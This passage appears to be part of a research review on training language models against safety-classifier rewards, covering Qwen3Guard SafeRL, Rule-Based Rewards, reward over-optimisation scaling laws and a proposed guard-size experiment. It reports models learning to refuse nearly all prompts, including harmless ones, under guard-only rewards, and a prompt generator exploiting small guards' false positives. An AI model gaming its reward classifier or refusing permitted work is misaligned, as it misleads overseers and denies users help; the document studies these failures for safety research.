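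*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces a graph of this effect by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised replies against one reward model and scored them with a separate reference model. The horizontal axis shows how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point, and the gap between the two scores shows how much it has exploited quirks of the first reward model. The graph covers reward models of several sizes, and both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

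Answer checkers can lose accuracy quickly in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger model. Another study used a model's own majority vote as the answer key. Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For Llama Guard 3, people would label a sample of replies from each stage, and the trainer would recalculate t and f for both sizes. The trainer should also calculate f separately for refusals and helpful answers, because a single average can hide growing pressure to refuse.

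## Experiments that trained a model on a guard's score

When Alibaba's Qwen team rewarded a 4B chat model only for replies that a 4B guard labelled safe, the model learned to refuse 97% of test prompts. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals cut refusals to 5%, but a larger judge rated 13.5% of the replies unsafe. Neither this experiment nor a later one with the same guard family compared guards of different sizes. The best evidence on size comes from experiments in 2022 and 2024 in which OpenAI researchers used other kinds of judge as rewards.

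### Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can answer directly or think first, into Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The training prompts were all harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, some plain and some disguised. The model generated eight replies to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, since those provide no contrast to learn from. This left 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with thinking.

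The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the 4B Qwen3Guard labels both the thinking and the final reply "safe", and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" earns nothing. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score h from a separate model, WorldPM:

- min(−10, h) if the guard labels the thinking or the reply unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the guard labels the reply a refusal
- h for any other reply

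The report does not make clear whether "controversial" counts as unsafe in the hybrid reward. The team used a 235B Qwen chat model and WildGuard as judges to avoid grading the model with the guard whose scores trained it. WildGuard also detected refusals. All figures in the table are percentages. Arena-Hard compares the quality of chat replies, and GPQA tests knowledge.

| Mode and reward | Safe, 235B judge | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA |
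| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward did not favor helpful answers over refusals, and the model began refusing harmless requests as well. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model refused about 2,135 prompts when answering directly, including at least 135 of the harmless ones (64%).

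The hybrid reward makes refusing much less attractive. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and the guard passes such answers with probability q. Answering then earns 3q − 10(1 − q) on average, while refusing earns −5, so answering is better if

q > 5/13, or about 38%

On a harmless request, refusing would earn a higher reward than answering only if the guard flagged more than 62% of good answers. Under the guard-only reward, refusing earned more whenever the guard falsely flagged answers more often than refusals.

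By the same calculation, complying with a harmful request earns more reward than refusing if the model finds a style of harmful answer that the guard misses more than 38% of the time. This risk is new, because under the guard-only reward, a harmful answer that the guard missed could earn no more than a refusal.

A safe reply that isn't a refusal usually earns more than either, and the model seems to have learned to write them. It refused about 117 of the 2,210 prompts in direct mode, so it replied to at least 1,883 of the harmful prompts without refusing. Most of those replies must be safe by the 235B judge's standard, perhaps because they steer towards a harmless version of the request. They are probably harder to judge than refusals, so the guard's errors matter more here than under the guard-only reward.

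The Qwen team says the hybrid model keeps its general abilities. Its chat replies improve slightly on Arena-Hard. But with thinking on, its score drops by 4.7 points on GPQA and from 65.6 to 63.5 on a mathematics competition. The report gives one result for each setting, so it isn't clear whether these losses would recur.

### Whether the model exploited the guard

After training, WildGuard rates 98.1% of the hybrid model's direct replies safe, while the 235B judge rates 86.5% safe. This 11.6-point gap doesn't by itself show that the model learned to write harmful replies that guards pass, because the two judges already differed by 17.2 points before training.

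The disagreement grew in relative terms. The 235B judge flagged about 1.5 times as many replies as WildGuard before training and seven times as many afterwards. That could happen even if the model did not exploit the guard, because training against a guard removes the harm that guards detect and leaves mostly harm that they miss or borderline content that they permit.

A better test is whether the share of replies that the 235B judge flags but WildGuard passes rose during training. In direct mode, this share fell from at least 17.2%, when the 235B judge flagged 52.5% of replies and WildGuard flagged 35.3%, to at most 13.5%, when the judge flagged only 13.5% in total. With thinking on, the share was at least 15.2% before training and between 14.0% and 16.6% afterwards, so it could have risen or fallen.

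This is only weak evidence against exploitation. WildGuard didn't supply the reward, so comparing it with the 235B judge could miss a weakness specific to Qwen3Guard. The judge isn't fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because a closely related Qwen model helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data, so both may fail to detect the same kinds of harm. Human ratings of replies from before and after training that the 4B guard passed would be much more informative.

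### Another model family member as judge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, also used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to decide when to look up written safety rules before answering. Apart from deductions for faulty use of the look-up tool and badly formatted replies, the reward was:

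- for a harmful prompt, 1.5 if the reply is safe
- for a harmless but sensitive prompt, 0.5 if the reply is safe, plus 1.0 if the model answers instead of refusing

A refusal of a harmless prompt therefore earns 0.5, while an answer earns at least 1.0 even if the guard wrongly flags it as unsafe. False alarms can't make refusing more rewarding than answering, as long as the guard correctly distinguishes the two.

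The models first learned to imitate examples from a larger model and were then trained with reinforcement learning. When the replies to a prompt were split between looking up rules and answering directly, the second stage gave extra weight to the rarer choice. Each cell gives the average safety rate, then the average over-refusal rate, in percent.

| Trained model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
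| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 65.7 / 6.0 | 96.0 / 16.3 | 98.9 / 6.0 |
| 8B | 68.9 / 5.1 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 |
| 14B | 73.8 / 5.9 | 97.6 / 17.0 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

These results look better than those for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, but the judge was Qwen3Guard 8B. If the models learned to exploit errors common to the Qwen3Guard family, this judge would count the harmful replies as safe.

The low over-refusal rate also depends heavily on one of the five test sets. On OR-Bench-Hard, the 4B model's rate fell from 19.8% before any training to 6.0% at the end, probably helped by the sensitive training prompts, which came from the same OR-Bench project. On the other four sets, the average rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, so the model became somewhat more cautious on less familiar prompts.

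Such results are hard to compare across papers because the judges differ. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3Guard 8B rated 27% of the original Qwen3-4B's replies to harmful prompts as safe, counting "controversial" as unsafe. In the Qwen team's own test with thinking on, the 235B judge rated 44% of the same model's replies as safe, and WildGuard rated 59% as safe. The two groups may have run the model with different settings, but a stricter judge gives the original model a lower score, which leaves more room for a reported gain.

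### A reward that collapsed on a second opinion

Lee and colleagues tested small guards as rewards for training a prompt generator, a model that developers can use before release to search for requests that make a chatbot misbehave. The generator received a higher reward when the guard gave the chatbot's replies a higher harm probability. It could therefore exploit the guard's false positives, which reward prompts that don't lead to harmful replies.

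Llama Guard 3 8B then checked the results. It scored five chatbot replies to each of 1,024 prompts from the trained generator.

| Guard supplying the reward | Size | Reward in training | Score from Llama Guard 3 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateBERT | 110M | 0.84 | 0.00 | 8 h 32 min |
| RoBERTa-R4 | 125M | 0.84 | 0.00 | 12 h 19 min |
| Distilled student | 435M | 0.83 | 0.82 | 9 h 8 min |
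| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | not given | 0.99 | 17 h 23 min |

The three small guards gave almost the same reward during training, so a developer watching only the reward couldn't have told the successful run from the two failures. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a language model exploiting a safety classifier's errors.

This is not good evidence that small guards are easier to exploit, because HateBERT and RoBERTa-R4 were made to detect hate speech and were very poor at judging chatbot replies to begin with. On WildGuardTest replies, their F1 scores were 0.08 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary encoders with the same 110M and 125M parameter counts on the data they used for the 435M student. These averaged 0.66 and 0.69 over four test sets, compared with 0.30 for HateBERT and 0.22 for RoBERTa-R4, so encoders this small can judge harm far better with suitable training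 data. Using them as rewards would have largely separated the effect of size from that of training data, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

The student's checked score of 0.82 may also be too high, because Llama Guard 3 was both its teacher and the checker. If the student had learned a false positive from Llama Guard 3, the generator could exploit it and Llama Guard 3 would still label the output harmful. A guard with different training data would have been a fairer check.

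Using the 435M student instead of Llama Guard 3 cut training time by almost half. But the run with the 125M guard took three hours longer than the one with the student, so training time doesn't depend only on the guard's size. The chatbot still has to write several replies to every prompt, whichever guard scores them.

### Grader size in Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, came closer to a size ablation. Working at OpenAI, they broke good behaviour down into 21 yes/no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains disallowed content, apologises, or answers at least part of the request. A grader, which is a chat model with written instructions and examples, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is

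reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where the φᵢ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them. The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ so that ideal replies would outrank worse ones.

They compared graders of four sizes, with size given as training compute instead of parameter count. The ranking errors in the table are the share of comparisons in which a worse reply gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

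| | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, relative to Large | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Average accuracy on all statements | 44% | 68% | 75% | 94% |
| Accuracy on "contains disallowed content" | 7% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Accuracy on "answers at least part of the request" | 63% | 35% | 77% | 90% |
| Ranking errors, prompts that call for a plain refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
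| Ranking errors, prompts that the model should answer | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Mu and colleagues then trained a medium-sized chat model with each grader. The trained model's safety was about the same with larger graders, but it over-refused less. Its refusal style was good with small graders, worse with medium-sized ones and good again with the largest. They suggest that small graders mainly encourage refusal, so the model gets plenty of practice at refusing well.

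The accuracy figures help explain the over-refusals. Graders from Small upwards are almost equally good at spotting disallowed content, which is consistent with most guard families, where accuracy changes little with size. But the larger graders are much better at recognising whether a reply answers the request. A weak grader can therefore penalise most harmful replies but often fails to reward helpful ones, so the model being trained can reliably earn reward by refusing.

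The XSmall grader is nearly always wrong about disallowed content, yet safety barely declines, probably because the fitted weights compensate. Fitting can reduce or even reverse the influence of a score that is reliably wrong, and the total reward misranks only about 5% of the comparisons on prompts that call for a plain refusal. A trainer who uses a guard's verdict directly as the reward doesn't get this correction.

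These results may exaggerate how much size would matter for guards. The graders were chat models that followed instructions and had no training as safety classifiers, and guard training tends to narrow the gap between models of different sizes. The Large grader also did all the automatic evaluation based on these statements, which could have favoured the model trained on its grades.

Two outside classifiers provide a check on the main training run, which used the Large grader. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the grader flagged 4.0% of the trained model's replies as unsafe, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 4.1%, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.8%. If the model had learned to exploit its grader, the other two should have flagged a much larger share than the grader did.

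Mu and colleagues also saw a model refuse everything when its reward included no guard or grader. They had trained a reward model on human ratings that contained too few examples of bad refusals. The resulting chat model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. They then added more refusals with low ratings to the data, and a second reward model trained on it did not cause this problem.

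### Reward-model size and over-optimisation

The most systematic experiment on size is older and concerns general preferences instead of harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6B reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 90,000 of the 6B model's choices between two replies. They then trained a 1.2B language model against each small reward model and used the 6B model to measure the true score.

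The true score first rose and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the curve

true score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The coefficient α was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while β was smaller for larger reward models. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the true score peaks, and the height of the peak:

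d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

peak score = β × exp(α/β − 1)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at d = 4.5. By then, the smaller model's score has fallen back to 1.12. But at d = 1 both reward models give a true score of 1, so a short training run might show no difference between them, even if the smaller one would do much worse later.

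Size may matter mainly because it makes a reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, even if one is smaller and had more training data. If this also held for guards, the small differences in accuracy within most families would lead to small differences in training results. But F1 doesn't capture the pattern of a guard's errors, so it would be a poor substitute for training a model on the guard's score.

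A 6B model gained less from training than a 1.2B model, but both reached their best true score after moving about the same distance from their starting points. The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More recent work has looked mainly at the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70B reward model. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory limits the achievable gain in true score to roughly

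gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the compared replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Peak true scores followed the predicted square-root-of-log pattern at all three sizes. For the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

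Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a new one. Their results therefore don't cover the drift towards unfamiliar replies that reinforcement learning can cause.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trains one chat model against several sizes of the same guard and checks the results with an independent judge. Qwen3Guard would suit such a test well because its three sizes share one training recipe and the Qwen team has already described how to train Qwen3-4B against one of them.

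The researchers would start every run from the same chat model and use the same prompts, about half of them harmless. Each guard would need at least three runs with different random seeds, for at least nine runs. The reward in every run should combine the guard's verdict with the same helpfulness score. If the reward used only the guard's verdict, all the models would probably learn to refuse, which would hide any difference between the guards.

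Before training, the researchers would set each guard's threshold so that all three wrongly flag the same share of the starting model's safe replies. Otherwise, one guard could produce a safer model just by being stricter. Qwen3Guard outputs a label by default, so they would have to apply the threshold to the probabilities of its three labels.

The judge should come from a different model family and be trained on different data. People should also rate a few hundred replies from the start, middle and end of each run, without knowing which guard supplied the reward. The most useful measurement would be the share of all replies that the guard passes and the raters find harmful. If that share rises during training, the model is probably exploiting the guard. A constant difference between the guard's verdicts and the ratings would more likely come from different content policies.

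The runs would need to continue until the raters' scores stop improving, because Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that size matters most late in training. The researchers should compare the models both at equal distances from the starting point and after equal numbers of steps. With 2,000 harmful test prompts and about 10% unsafe replies, the margin of error for one model would be about ±1.3 percentage points, not counting differences between seeds.

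Additional runs could separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers would flip some of the 8B guard's verdicts at random until its recall and false positive rate on the starting model's replies matched those of the 0.6B guard. If training with the 0.6B guard then produced a less safe model than training with the altered 8B guard, the cause would probably be guard errors that the model can learn to trigger repeatedly.

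The same design could include the four DeBERTa encoders from HarmAug. Their accuracy depends much more on size than Qwen3Guard's does in English, so any effect of guard size on training should be easier to detect with them.
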